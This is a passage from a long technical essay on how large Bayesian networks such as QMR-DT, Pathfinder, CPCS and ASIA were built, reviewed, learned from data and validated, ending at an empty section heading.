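One minute per number is only a convenient guess. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1999) describes a network for cancer of the oesophagus. The researchers obtained 150 to 200 probabilities an hour from two cancer specialists by putting each question in words beside a scale marked with both numbers and phrases. The expert behind Pathfinder was faster still, supplying 13,736 probabilities in 39 hours, or one every ten seconds (Heckerman, 1991, *Probabilistic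 Similarity Networks*). At that speed, a reviewer could read through PATHFINDER's tables in 200 hours and MILDEW's in 1,500.

But these experts were giving their own opinions, so a reviewer who doubts a number has to find other evidence, and there may be very little. Van der Gaag and colleagues searched the medical literature thoroughly and found hardly any usable figures, and the hospital had too few patient records to supply the probabilities. Building the graph took even longer than estimating the probabilities. The specialists spent two years in interviews about the project's full graph, which had over 70 nodes, and then about two months on the probabilities for 40 nodes.

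A reviewer can save a lot of time by starting with the probabilities that most affect the result. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) examines the same oesophagus network, which by then had 932 probabilities. Before any findings were entered, only 206 of them affected the result. The influential probabilities usually change with the findings, so the researchers repeated the analysis for 156 patients. This method cannot reveal a missing arrow, however, because it varies only the probabilities already in the network.

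Checking the missing arrows takes additional work that the table leaves out. PATHFINDER's 109 nodes form 5,886 pairs, and only 195 of them have an arrow. CPCS has over 99,000 pairs without one. Checking those at a minute each would take about 1,650 hours, though a specialist could save time by dismissing many of them in groups.

Some recent networks are small. Two of the forensic networks that Keppens used in 2026 have only 5 and 14 nodes. Leonelli's bnRep collection held 214 networks when it was announced, most of them from papers published since 2020. bnRep's *overview* lists each network's nodes, arrows, parameters and largest number of parents, among other measures, so a reviewer can estimate the work of checking a network before opening a table. The collection also records whether the probabilities came from data, experts or elsewhere. This partly answers Cheeseman's old question about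 MUNIN, but the source is recorded only for the network as a whole, not for each number in it.

### Turning a diagnostic program into QMR-DT

The builders of QMR-DT started from INTERNIST-1, an older diagnostic program, instead of asking experts for 40,740 probabilities. INTERNIST-1 had a profile for each disease that listed its findings, with a code from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease had each finding. *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (Henrion 2013, first published in 1991) estimates that this knowledge base took about 25 person-years of work. That is roughly an hour for each link between a disease and a finding, which suggests that one minute is too little time to check a link.

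Shwe and colleagues turned every listed finding into an arrow. They then asked Randolph Miller, one of the program's main developers, what probability each code stood for. He gave 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985, so the network's 40,740 arrows have only five different probabilities. A reviewer can consider those five in a few minutes. But a finding with code 3 gets a probability of 0.50 whether it occurs in 40% of patients or 60%, and the reviewer would have to check the medical evidence to find out which.

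INTERNIST-1 had no figures for how common each disease was, so Shwe and colleagues took them from a national survey of 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. About 60% of the disease names closely matched a name in the survey. For the rest, the team used an approximate match, and they adjusted obvious outliers by their own judgement. Someone reading the finished network can't tell a prior that came from a close match from one that was adjusted. All the priors describe hospital patients, and a family doctor would see a very different mix of diseases.

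### Noisy-OR

On average, ten diseases point to each finding in QMR-DT. A full conditional probability table for ten yes-or-no parents has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and 4,040 such tables would contain about 4.1 million numbers. The real total would be higher still, because each extra parent doubles a table and some findings have many more than ten. The builders avoided these tables by using a noisy-OR, which needs only one number for each arrow:

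*P*(finding | diseases present) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the first disease would produce the finding if it were the only one present. Each disease can cause the finding independently of the others, and the finding is absent only if none of them causes it. If one disease causes a cough in 80% of patients and another in 50%, a patient with both has a cough with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

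The drawback of a noisy-OR is that it restricts how diseases can interact. An extra disease can never make a finding less likely. But if one disease lowers the potassium in a patient's blood and another raises it, having both should make low potassium less likely than having the first alone. A doctor could correct this in a full table, which has a row for patients with both diseases. Because a noisy-OR has no such row, a doctor who checked each of its numbers separately might approve them all and miss the error.

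Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, a paper from the late 1980s, compared the noisy-OR rule with an expert's estimates in a network of about 30 nodes on root damage in apple trees. The expert estimated a tree's chance of growing late in the season as 0.1 with none of the listed causes, 0.6 after a warm autumn, 0.8 after late pruning and 0.9 after both. The noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.91 for both causes, where dividing by 0.9 avoids counting the unlisted causes twice.

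For another symptom, the rule replaced 18 numbers with 5, and the largest difference from the expert's figures was 0.15. An error of that size might matter in a close decision, but the rule came close to what this expert believed. The comparison covered only a few tables for one expert, and its standard was his opinions, not observations of apple trees.

### Leak probabilities

No network lists every cause of a cough, so a noisy-OR uses a leak probability to allow for unlisted causes. Without it, the model would make a cough impossible in a patient with none of the listed diseases. In the version of the formula in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (2011), the leak acts like one more disease that is always present.

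A finding's single leak probability has to cover laboratory errors, drugs, injuries and every disease the builders left out. Henrion's version of the network included 576 of an estimated 750 diseases in internal medicine. He and his colleagues derived the leaks from another INTERNIST-1 code, the "import", which rates from 1 to 5 how strongly a doctor should feel compelled to explain a finding. Import is related to how often a finding occurs without a listed cause, but it isn't the same thing.

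The leak probabilities in QMR-DT range from 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.153, according to *Recognition Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013). To check one directly, a reviewer would need to know how often the finding occurs in people with none of the network's diseases, and few hospitals could supply that figure.

A leak can greatly affect the computed probability of a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000 and causes a certain finding 80% of the time. If the leak is 0.001 and no other listed disease causes the finding, the finding raises the probability of the disease to 0.44. If the leak is 0.01, the probability is only 0.07. Both leaks are small, so a reviewer could easily accept either one.

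A leak also gives every patient the same chance of an unexplained finding. In QMR-DT's thyroid case, a leak could allow for the contraceptive pill's average effect on the hormone level, but it would apply equally to patients who had never taken the pill.

### Sampling in place of a calculation

A reviewer who accepted every number in QMR-DT still could not follow its calculations. Its 534 diseases can combine in 2⁵³⁴ ways. Shwe and Cooper (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, first published in 1990, considered a hypothetical computer that could do 100 billion multiplications a second. Applying Bayes' theorem directly would take it more than 10¹⁴⁴ years. A faster exact method, QuickScore, took about ten minutes on a desktop computer of the time for a patient with 12 findings. But its running time grows exponentially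 with the number of findings, and Shwe and Cooper's two test patients had 50 and 51 positive findings.

They used random sampling instead, in a method called likelihood weighting:

1. The program picks a random set of diseases, favouring those that a rough first calculation suggests.
2. It gives the set a weight, which is larger if these diseases would make the patient's findings likely. The weight also corrects for the favouring in the first step.
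3. It repeats this many thousands of times.
4. The estimated probability of a disease is the share of the total weight that belongs to sets containing it.

A person could check any single trial by hand, but the answer is an average over tens of thousands of trials. Shwe and Cooper also had no exact answer to compare it with. They ran the program for 64 hours per patient and treated the result as their best estimate. Separate runs gave similar results, but Shwe and Cooper wrote that they were "not certain" the estimates were reasonably close to the model's true answers.

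In one of the two cases, the patient had secondary pulmonary hypertension. The 64-hour run ranked it 211th, with a probability of 0.00066, and put *primary* pulmonary hypertension first at 0.99. A reviewer tracing this mistake would have to consider whether it came from a wrong number, a missing arrow or a sampling error, while a mistake in ASIA could only come from the model.

Henrion's 1991 paper proposed a method that is easier to check. His program searches for the most probable combinations of diseases and calculates upper and lower limits on their probabilities. The limits narrow as the search continues, and users can see from them how far the estimate could be from the model's exact answer. The combinations it finds also resemble the scenarios that Henrion and Druzdzel had used to explain why a man was sneezing. The search is efficient only if a small fraction of the combinations accounts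 for most of the probability. Henrion thought this was usual in medicine because few patients have more than five or six diseases at once.

### CPCS and the need for Netview

CPCS began as a program that simulated patients with liver and bile-duct diseases to test medical students. Unlike INTERNIST-1, it included the intermediate states through which a disease produces its symptoms. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (Pradhan, Provan and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1994) describes software that automatically generated a Bayesian network from CPCS. The software turned each disease, intermediate state and finding into a node, each causal link into an arrow and each frequency code into a probability.

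The original authors had not designed their program with probabilities in mind, so the team had to correct the network by hand, making what it describes as minor but numerous changes. They removed nodes that were by-products of the conversion, made node values consistent and confirmed that each node's values were mutually exclusive. They also had to assess more than 560 probabilities themselves, including priors for 74 risk factors and leak probabilities for the other nodes.

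Diseases in CPCS can be absent, mild, moderate or severe, so the team replaced the noisy-OR with a noisy-MAX. Each cause independently produces some level of the effect, and the effect takes the highest of these levels. A full table for a four-level node with five four-level parents would need 3,072 numbers, while the noisy-MAX needs only 60 by the team's formula. The rule also assumes that several causes of moderate damage never add up to severe damage, which a doctor may or may not accept for a particular organ.

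With 448 nodes and 908 arrows, the network was too large for the available software. Most programs could show only a fixed picture of the whole graph, which made editing very hard. Pradhan and colleagues therefore wrote Netview, which displayed a chosen node with its causes and effects and rearranged the picture for each selection. Users could filter the nodes by labels such as "symptom" or "liver disease", so that a stomach specialist saw only the relevant part. The program also kept old versions and marked changes in colour.

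Netview made CPCS easier to review, but the numbers in a partial view can differ from those in the full network. When a user exports part of the network, the program adds the effects of the omitted diseases to the leaks. The team proved that this adjustment is sound for networks arranged in levels with no arrows within a level. An enlarged liver has many possible causes in CPCS, but in a part built around one infection of the bile ducts, it has a single cause and a larger leak that represents all the others. A specialist who reviewed only that part could judge the one arrow but could not tell which diseases the leak included.

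### Similarity networks and partitions in Pathfinder

Pathfinder's builders had no existing knowledge base to convert, and their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, could not draw the whole network directly. David Heckerman's memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023) explains that Nathwani found it hard to think about how a finding distinguished among all the diseases at once. He preferred to compare two diseases and ask which findings told them apart.

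Heckerman designed the similarity network around this habit. Nathwani first drew a graph that joined the pairs of diseases he was comfortable comparing. For each pair, he then drew a small network containing only the findings that helped distinguish the two diseases. A program called SimNet merged the small networks into one. This took about 35 hours. Comparing pairs also reminded Nathwani of several findings he had forgotten to include in the previous version.

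A second device, the partition, reduced the number of probabilities Nathwani had to give. For each finding, he grouped the diseases in which the finding was equally likely and gave one set of probabilities per group. One microscopic feature needed only five groups for all 63 diseases. Heckerman reports that the complete network required 74,854 probabilities, and that 61,118 of them came from the partitions.

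Partitions also removed meaningless differences between probability estimates. Nathwani could rarely repeat his own estimates to more than one significant figure. Without partitions, he had judged the same probability many times for similar diseases and given slightly different answers, so a finding seemed to distinguish diseases when he believed it did not. Some of the probabilities were around one in a million, according to Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, so a pathologist would need about ten million cases to see such an event ten times.

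A reviewer with the partitions could check Nathwani's 13,736 judgements in 229 hours at a minute each. The bnlearn repository counts 72,079 parameters for the published network, and checking them all at the same rate would take about five times as long. The full tables, which an outsider is most likely to see, omit the partitions, the builders' best aid to checking. They repeat the same numbers for every disease in a group without recording why the numbers are equal. *Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (Mahoney and Laskey, 2013) points out that a reader of such tables cannot tell a deliberate equality from an accidental one.

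### Modules and reusable parts

Mahoney and Laskey, whose paper first appeared in 1996, were building networks to help military analysts work out which enemy units were present, what they were doing and how long they would stay. Most of these networks had a hundred or more nodes, and the finished system would have thousands. Mahoney and Laskey considered a network of that size too complex to understand as a whole, and a single table too small a unit for designing it. They proposed designing it in modules of intermediate size, each of which had to make sense to an expert and fit with the others into one consistent probability model.

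The team borrowed other ideas from software engineering. A template for equipment losses, for example, could be reused for each type of vehicle. When a module was not ready, they put in a "stub", such as a single node for whether the terrain was suitable or a simplified model with made-up numbers. A mistake in a template appears in every copy, but one correction can fix them all, which saves a reviewer time. Stubs are harmless if someone replaces them, so a reviewer needs a list of those that remain.

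Neil, Fenton and Nielson (2000) proposed similar reusable fragments, called idioms, in *Building large-scale Bayesian networks* and used them to build networks that predict software safety. They wrote that existing software could run large networks efficiently, but that practitioners had no guidelines for building them. Idioms help with the graph because a reviewer who knows them can recognise them in a new network. Obtaining the probabilities, the other barrier they identified, requires other methods.

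Mahoney and Laskey tested each module in three ways. Experts reviewed all the definitions, assumptions and probabilities together. They also studied charts that ranked the possible observations by their effect on a conclusion, and the team corrected the inconsistencies they found. The experts then judged the network's answers in prepared scenarios. For the whole system, there are too many possible scenarios to test, since 30 yes-or-no observations can combine in over a billion ways. Dividing the system into largely independent modules reduces this problem, but Mahoney and Laskey warned that someone has to verify that independence.

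### The errors that builders found

Builders did find mistakes by inspecting their networks. In the apple-tree project, the expert first drew arrows from records of cold weather to cold damage in the orchard and to reports of cold damage in the region. When asked whether the damage and the reports were independent once the weather was known, he decided they were not. The network lacked a node for actual cold damage in the region, and adding one solved the problem. On another occasion, the network gave a fungicide a lower value than the expert did. He examined the network's reasoning in detail and concluded that it was right.

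Checking Pathfinder was harder. The theorem that guaranteed a valid merged network did not allow probabilities of zero, and Pathfinder had many. Nathwani therefore spent more than eight hours inspecting the merged graph and checking whether he believed the independences it implied, a process he called "quite painful". Heckerman did not consider this a general solution, because an expert who struggles to draw a whole network should not be expected to validate it afterwards.

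The zeros also made later changes harder. When the team judged a combination of findings impossible, they filled the tables that depended on it with zeros. If they later decided the combination was possible, they had to remember to replace the zeros with real numbers. Heckerman reports that, despite their care, they made several errors in the late stages. He suggested that a program could flag such gaps automatically. The maintainer of bnlearn has checked that the probabilities in every published table add up to one and that no table refers to a missing node. These checks catch formal errors, but they would miss a number that is wrong but plausible.

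Most of the testing used imagined patients. Nathwani tried about 70 on the final version of Pathfinder, and when he disliked a diagnosis, he and Heckerman could usually find the cause and correct it easily. This supports the claim that a network's builders can trace its mistakes. But 70 cases can test only a small part of a network with 74,854 probabilities, and Nathwani would have missed any wrong diagnosis that looked right to him.

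Heckerman later compared the final version with its predecessor on 53 real cases and investigated the 15 in which Nathwani's ratings of the two differed most. In one case, a gap left by the zeros had caused a poor result. In four others, Heckerman could identify the probabilities responsible but could not explain why they had become better or worse. This search could not have found a mistake that affected both versions equally.

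An earlier test of the predecessor had exposed a different kind of error. Nathwani had stated that a certain cluster of cells never occurred in most of the diseases, which made the program do badly in many cases. While examining real tissue for the test, he saw small numbers of these clusters where he had not expected them. He would not have found this error by rereading his tables, because they matched what he believed.

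## Studies of networks learned from data

The specialists behind the oesophagus network spent two years in interviews about its graph. A structure-learning algorithm can often choose a network's arrows from existing records within minutes, and software can then fill in the tables by counting cases. Slides on the bnlearn website give two more reasons for using data: clinicians "cannot scale to complex phenomena", and they often disagree with each other.

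Leonelli calls Bayesian networks the "gold standard for causal modeling" and writes that they show cause and effect rather than just correlation. If an expert drew the arrows, a reviewer can ask the expert what each one means, but the meaning of an arrow learned from data depends on how the algorithm chose it.

### How an algorithm chooses the arrows

Three nodes can form 25 directed graphs without loops. ASIA's eight nodes can form about 780 billion, and ten nodes about 4 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion graphs a second would need more than 130 years to get through the ten-node graphs, so most algorithms search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

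Score-based algorithms give each graph a score and search for a high one. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = Σ *N*ᵢⱼₖ ln( *N*ᵢⱼₖ / *N*ᵢⱼ ) − ½ *F* ln *N*

The sum runs over every node *i*, every combination *j* of its parents' values and every value *k* of the node. *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of records with that combination of parents' values, and *N*ᵢⱼₖ is the number of those in which the node has value *k*. This first part measures how well the graph fits the data, and adding an arrow never worsens the fit. The second part penalizes complexity and depends on the number of parameters *F* and the total number of records *N*.

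BIC favors adding an arrow only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. If a set of records matched ASIA's probabilities exactly, the arrow from smoking to bronchitis would raise the score with only about 40 records. The arrow from a visit to Asia to tuberculosis would need more than 11,500, because such visits and tuberculosis are both rare. With 10,000 patients, BIC would leave out this true arrow. When Pratt found an arrow missing from ASIA, he could dispute its absence as a claim about disease, but a missing arrow in a learned network may just mean that there were too few records.

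The simplest search method is hill climbing. It starts with no arrows, tries every possible addition, removal or reversal of one arrow, makes the change that raises the score most, and repeats until no change raises it. It can get stuck on a graph that scores higher than any graph one change away but is not the best overall. A variant called tabu search temporarily accepts some lower scores to escape from such graphs. Exact methods guarantee the best score under certain limits, but usually only for up to a few tens of variables.

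Constraint-based algorithms use statistical tests of independence instead of a score. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

1. It starts with a link between every pair of quantities.
2. It removes a link if the two quantities are independent in the data, either on their own or once the values of one or more others are known.
3. It looks for two unlinked quantities that are both linked to a third. If knowing the third was not needed to make the two independent, both arrows must point to it.
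4. It gives directions to any other links that could point only one way without contradicting the earlier results.

In ASIA, tuberculosis and lung cancer meet this last condition, so both arrows must point to "tuberculosis or lung cancer". Readers find explaining away very confusing, but it provides the algorithm's best evidence for which way an arrow points.

The PC algorithm assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph. ASIA violates this assumption because the two diseases fully determine the value of its node "tuberculosis or lung cancer". Once both diseases are known, that node adds no information about the X-ray. Even with unlimited data, the algorithm would find the node and the X-ray independent given the diseases and would delete the true arrow between them.

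Hybrid algorithms combine the two approaches. They use independence tests to decide which links are possible, then run hill climbing on those links only.

### What the records cannot decide

The graphs A→B→C, A←B←C and A←B→C all imply that A and C are related but become independent once B is known. They are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences despite their different arrows. No amount of observational data can tell them apart, and BIC gives them equal scores. The other way to orient the two arrows, A→B←C, differs because A and C start out independent and become related once B is known.

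Three of ASIA's eight arrows can be reversed without changing the independences, although not in every combination. They are the arrows from a visit to Asia to tuberculosis, from smoking to lung cancer, and from smoking to bronchitis. The data therefore can't determine the direction of the arrows that describe what causes the diseases.

Suppose an algorithm returned ASIA with an arrow from lung cancer to smoking. The table for lung cancer would contain only the figure 0.055, and the table for smoking would give 0.91 for people with lung cancer and 0.48 for others. Every prediction from observations would stay the same, including a 10% chance of lung cancer for a smoker. But if a campaign stopped everyone from smoking, the original network would predict a fall in lung cancer to 1%, while the reversed one would still predict 5.5%, because its arrow makes smoking a consequence of cancer.

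The share of reversible arrows varies greatly between networks. *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2022) lists this share for 16 published networks. None of the arrows in MILDEW are reversible, compared with 9% in ALARM, 63% in PATHFINDER and all 17 in SACHS, a network of signalling molecules in cells.

A second problem arises when the records omit a common cause. Suppose the clinic never recorded whether its patients smoked. In ASIA, 57% of patients with lung cancer have bronchitis, compared with 44% of other patients, because smoking causes both. Without data on smoking, BIC would favour an arrow between the two diseases with about 2,200 records, a fifth of the number needed for the true arrow from Asia to tuberculosis. More records would only strengthen the support for the false arrow. A doctor who read it as cause and effect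 might treat bronchitis in the hope of preventing cancer.

### Recovering known networks

Researchers usually measure how often algorithms get the graph right by generating artificial records from a published network, running an algorithm on them and comparing the result with the original graph. In *Large-scale empirical validation of Bayesian Network structure learning algorithms with noisy data* (2020), Constantinou, Liu and colleagues tested 15 algorithms this way on six networks, including ASIA, ALARM and PATHFINDER. Their data sets ranged from 100 to a million records, and they learned about 10,000 graphs in seven months of computing time.

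The team also damaged the data to make them more like real records. They marked some values as missing, replaced others with wrong ones, merged categories and removed whole variables. All four kinds of damage together, mostly at a rate of 5% each, reduced accuracy by 30% to 37%. Algorithms designed to allow for hidden variables did not perform any better relative to the others when variables were missing.

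Tabu search did best on clean data, but plain hill climbing overtook it on damaged data. Tabu search still found graphs with better scores, but they were further from the true graph. An exact method was only occasionally the most accurate, even when it had time to finish. Constantinou and colleagues concluded that a better score does not necessarily mean a more accurate causal graph.

Kitson and Constantinou studied how the order of the columns in the data file, which should not matter, affects the learned network. The first arrow that hill climbing adds always has the same score in either direction, so the program chooses a direction by column order. In HAILFINDER, the first eight arrows all joined separate pairs of nodes, and column order decided the direction of each. Wrong directions at this stage can affect later choices.

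The researchers compared three column orders: alphabetical, a best order with causes before their effects, and the reverse of the best order. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect graph and falls with every false, missing or misdirected link. They did not penalise an algorithm for choosing a different but equivalent graph. These are the average results for hill climbing with between 1,000 and a million records:

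| Change | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Worst column order to best | +0.412 |
| Alphabetical order to best | +0.215 |
| 100 times as many records | +0.161 |
| Complexity penalty in BIC five times as large | −0.080 |

Putting the columns in the best order therefore helped more than collecting 100 times as much data. But choosing that order requires already knowing which quantities are causes and which are effects. Hybrid algorithms were also sensitive to column order, with an average change of about 0.26 from worst to best, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for constraint-based algorithms. Hill climbing ranked first of seven algorithms with the best order and fifth with the worst, which casts doubt on rankings from studies that used a single order.

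In these results, larger networks were not consistently harder to recover. With the columns in the best order and enough data, hill climbing perfectly recovered MILDEW, which has over half a million parameters, but its F1 score on ALARM, which has 509, reached only about 0.6. An algorithm may therefore easily recover a network that would take a person years to check, yet do poorly on one that is much easier to check.

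All these experiments assume that there is a true graph to recover. The artificial records come from a network without loops, so such a graph exists by design. Removing variables makes the test harder, but the remaining records still come from a known network. In real data, two quantities may affect each other, or the important causes may be unmeasured. There may then be no correct set of arrows among the measured variables.

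### Twenty-nine methods and one pandemic

Constantinou, Kitson and colleagues (2023), in *Open problems in causal structure learning*, applied 29 algorithms and averaging methods to British data on COVID-19. The data covered 17 quantities, such as infections, hospital admissions, lockdowns and deaths, on each of 866 days. Some methods could use several versions of the data, so the study produced 64 graphs. The researchers also drew a graph themselves, with 37 arrows. None of them was an epidemiologist, so they described their graph as common knowledge rather than the truth.

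The learned graphs had between 7 and 98 links. As networks with probability tables, they would need from 162 to more than five billion parameters. One algorithm gave one quantity 15 of its 16 possible parents. The format of the data mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Three methods produced networks with about 550 to 650 parameters when the team had sorted the measurements into four levels, and 20 million to four billion when it had not.

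Few learned graphs resembled the one the researchers had drawn. Most needed more corrections to match it than a graph with no links would have. Counting corrections favours sparse graphs, as the team had warned in its earlier study, but the learned graphs also did poorly on fairer measures. Some differed more from each other than from the researchers' graph.

The team also combined the results into seven averaged graphs, which captured real associations but often reversed their direction. All seven linked hospital cases with deaths, but none had an arrow from hospital cases to deaths. Only two had lockdowns affecting how much people moved around, rather than the reverse.

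Part of the problem was that no graph without loops could describe these data properly, because high infection numbers lead to lockdowns and lockdowns reduce later infections. The algorithms treated the days as separate cases and ignored their order, so they could not represent this cycle. Every averaged graph, and the researchers' own graph, implied that changing the number of infections would have little or no effect on deaths. This is probably because people die weeks after they become infected, but each row of the data described a single day.

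### A predictor or an account of causes

A learned network can be a compact way to predict one quantity from others, or an account of how those quantities affect each other. The COVID-19 study supports the first use much better than the second. Constantinou and colleagues found that very different graphs led to similar predictions but could lead to very different estimates of an intervention's effects. Similarly, Kitson and Constantinou found that changing the column order usually altered the graph a great deal but had much less effect on how well the network fitted the data.

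We would expect this from the theory, because equivalent graphs make identical predictions and nearly equivalent graphs make similar ones. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the arrows are right.

Even when a network is used only for prediction, a reader can see which quantities a prediction relies on. If every other quantity is known, a node's probability depends only on its parents, its children and its children's other parents. This set is the same in all equivalent graphs, so a reviewer can identify it even if some arrows point the wrong way. For instance, a hospital could discover that a network predicts a disease from how often patients visit a clinic, but the graph would not show whether fewer visits would make anyone healthier.

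### What the repairs restore

The simplest fix is to draw a link without an arrowhead wherever its direction could be reversed. ASIA would then have five arrows and three plain lines, and readers would be less likely to take the data as showing that smoking causes cancer. This helps prevent misreadings of direction, but it doesn't help with hidden causes or with links that the algorithm missed.

Researchers can also measure how stable each arrow is. In a bootstrap, a program draws many new samples from the original records, allowing repeats, and learns a graph from each one. An arrow that appears in 95% of the graphs depends less on a few unusual patients than one that appears in 40%. Shuffling the columns each time can also show which arrows depend on column order. But stable arrows can be wrong. With enough records and no data on smoking, the false link between bronchitis and lung cancer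 would appear in nearly every graph.

Some algorithms, such as FCI, can mark a link as the possible result of a hidden common cause, but their results have been inconsistent. In the COVID-19 study, nine experiments used such algorithms, and only three agreed on the same two hidden causes.

Experts can add constraints that fix the direction of arrows when observational data leave it open. They can forbid an arrow from lung cancer to age, require one from smoking to lung cancer, or put the variables in order of time. Some arrows in the finished graph then express what the experts believed beforehand, and readers need to know which ones. Otherwise an expert may mistake a familiar arrow for confirmation from the data.

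Language models could supply similar constraints with much less effort. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) suggests using them to generate hypotheses, but warns of "causal-washing", describing a method as causal without good evidence. The obvious procedure is to ask a model about every pair of variables and turn its answers into required or forbidden arrows.

The wording of the question matters, because the correct answer to "Does smoking cause abnormal X-rays?" is yes, although ASIA has no arrow between them. Someone who understood ASIA perfectly would say that one quantity affects the other in 18 of its 28 pairs, but only eight pairs have an arrow, so turning each "yes" into an arrow would add ten that do not belong. These answers would be more useful for putting causes before effects, the column order that helped hill climbing so much. An algorithm could then use the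 data to select which arrows to include.

Testing language models on the usual benchmarks would be misleading, because ASIA and ALARM have been public for decades and a model may reproduce their arrows from its training data. Replacing the node names with random strings would not affect hill climbing, apart from any change in column order, but it would remove the information a language model needs to infer the arrows. A fair test would need a network that could not have been in the training data, on a subject where the right answers are known. Even then, a model would probably do best on well-understood subjects, where experts could also supply the arrows. The 20 people who judged ASIA's pairs disagreed widely about some of them, and a language model trained on human writing may reproduce such disagreements or obscure them by giving one confident answer.

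Experiments provide the strongest evidence about the direction of an arrow. If researchers could randomly assign people to smoke or not, ASIA would predict lung cancer in 10% of the smokers and 1% of the others. The version with the reversed arrow would predict 5.5% in both groups, so a large enough trial would show which version was right. Random assignment also breaks the connection between smoking and any hidden cause of it. Biologists can run such experiments more easily than doctors. Karen Sachs and her colleagues learned the original SACHS network in 2005 partly from experiments in which they activated or blocked particular molecules. For most medical questions, such experiments would be unethical or too expensive, so researchers use hospital records instead.

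### Large networks from medical records

Some recent medical networks use data from far more patients than any of the early builders had. Ribeiro-Dantas, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning interpretable causal networks from very large datasets*, applied a new method to the records of 396,179 American breast cancer patients. The method separates genuine causes from possible ones and from links due to hidden causes. They report that more than 90% of the causal effects it predicted "appear correct". That is encouraging, but the true graph for real patients is unknown, so this figure cannot be compared with a score on ASIA or ALARM.

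*Electronic medical record-based causal network modeling for acute myocardial infarction diagnosis* describes a smaller network, built from data on 54 variables for 6,001 emergency patients in Beijing. It notes that the direction of a causal link can be hard to determine when two variables affect each other or share an unobserved cause, the same problems that arose with COVID-19.

Papanastasiou, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Large scale causal modeling to identify adults at risk*, used learned networks to look for adults with undiagnosed immunodeficiencies, immune disorders that leave people open to repeated infections. The 2024 preprint, *Causal modeling in large-scale data to improve identification of adults at risk*, describes four groups of American patients, 47,660 in all. Half had a diagnosis of immunodeficiency, and the other half were similar people without one.

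The team used several of the repairs, learning 200 graphs for each group from resampled data with shuffled columns and keeping the arrows that appeared often enough. The final graph for the first group, which had 229 arrows among 241 nodes according to the code notes on the bnlearn website, was small enough that a reader could look through its arrows in an afternoon.

Neutropenia, a low count of certain white blood cells, was a parent of the diagnosis in all four graphs. The other parents varied, and included pneumonia in the first group, influenza in the second, long-term use of antibiotics in the third and an underactive thyroid in the fourth. Some variation is reasonable because the groups had different entry criteria. For example, everyone in the first group had had pneumonia.

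The link between antibiotics and immunodeficiency is more likely to exist because people with an undiagnosed immunodeficiency get more infections, for which doctors prescribe antibiotics, than because antibiotics cause immunodeficiency. If so, the disease is a hidden common cause of the infections and the diagnosis, since the network has a node for the *diagnosis* but none for the disease. The code notes show that the team had forbidden any arrow leading out of the diagnosis, so every link to it had to point inwards and the direction was not learned from the data. This restriction makes sense for a tool that predicts a diagnosis from a patient's history.

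The team may have hidden other causes while preparing the data. When two conditions were very strongly associated, it kept only one. This and similar steps reduced the number of reasonably common conditions in the first group from 565 to 241. A removed condition could be the common cause of two that remained.

Papanastasiou and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models may fit their data equally well and that they cannot rule out unobserved causes. They write that their arrows represent "probabilistic associations, not strict chronological sequences". To support a causal reading, they cite the network's predictions for new patients, the stability of the arrows across samples, and calculations of how changing each condition would affect the odds of a diagnosis. But a graph with a reversed arrow can predict just as well and be just as stable, and the calculations depend on the arrows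 being correct.

The other support came from three immunologists who co-wrote the study. They compared the graphs with their own experience and earlier research, and agreed that the combinations of conditions could help doctors decide whom to test. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether pneumonia causes an immunodeficiency or results from one.

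## Tests of readable networks against real outcomes

The three immunologists checked the learned graphs against their own experience, which tested whether the networks agreed with specialists' beliefs. But specialists can be wrong, as Nathwani was about the cell clusters in Pathfinder's tables. Careful reading can reveal errors in how a table records what its builder meant, but someone has to compare the network with real cases to find out whether the builder was right.

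### Checking a model when there are no data

Builders often rely on experts because they have no data, so they also have nothing to test the finished network against. Pitchforth and Mengersen (*A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, 2013) faced this problem with a network that models how long it takes to process arriving passengers at Australian airports. The usual check is to ask the experts who built a network whether they agree with it. Pitchforth and Mengersen consider this check necessary but not sufficient, because experts rarely disagree with their own judgement. They suggest having one group of experts build the network and another review it.

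Their framework borrows seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, the field that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

| Kind of validity | Question about the network | Comparison for the airport network |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does it fit into an existing body of research? | Studies of terminals, security and wayfinding |
| Face | Do its graph, categories and numbers look right? | Opinions of experts |
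| Content | Does it include everything relevant and nothing else? | Factors that regulators consider important |
| Concurrent | Do parts of it match the same parts of related models? | A customer-satisfaction network for the same airport |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Cargo processing at a seaport |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | Students' progress through school |
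| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system does? | Observations, or a hypothetical model if there are none |

Some of these checks catch real mistakes with little effort. A node with the values "above twelve people" and "below twelve people" cannot represent exactly twelve. If no passengers arrive, the network should be certain that none go through processing. But six of the seven rows compare the network with opinions, publications or other models, so a network built on a false belief shared by a whole field could pass all six. Only predictive validity requires a comparison with the real system, and even there the framework accepts a hypothetical model instead.

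### How much one number can matter

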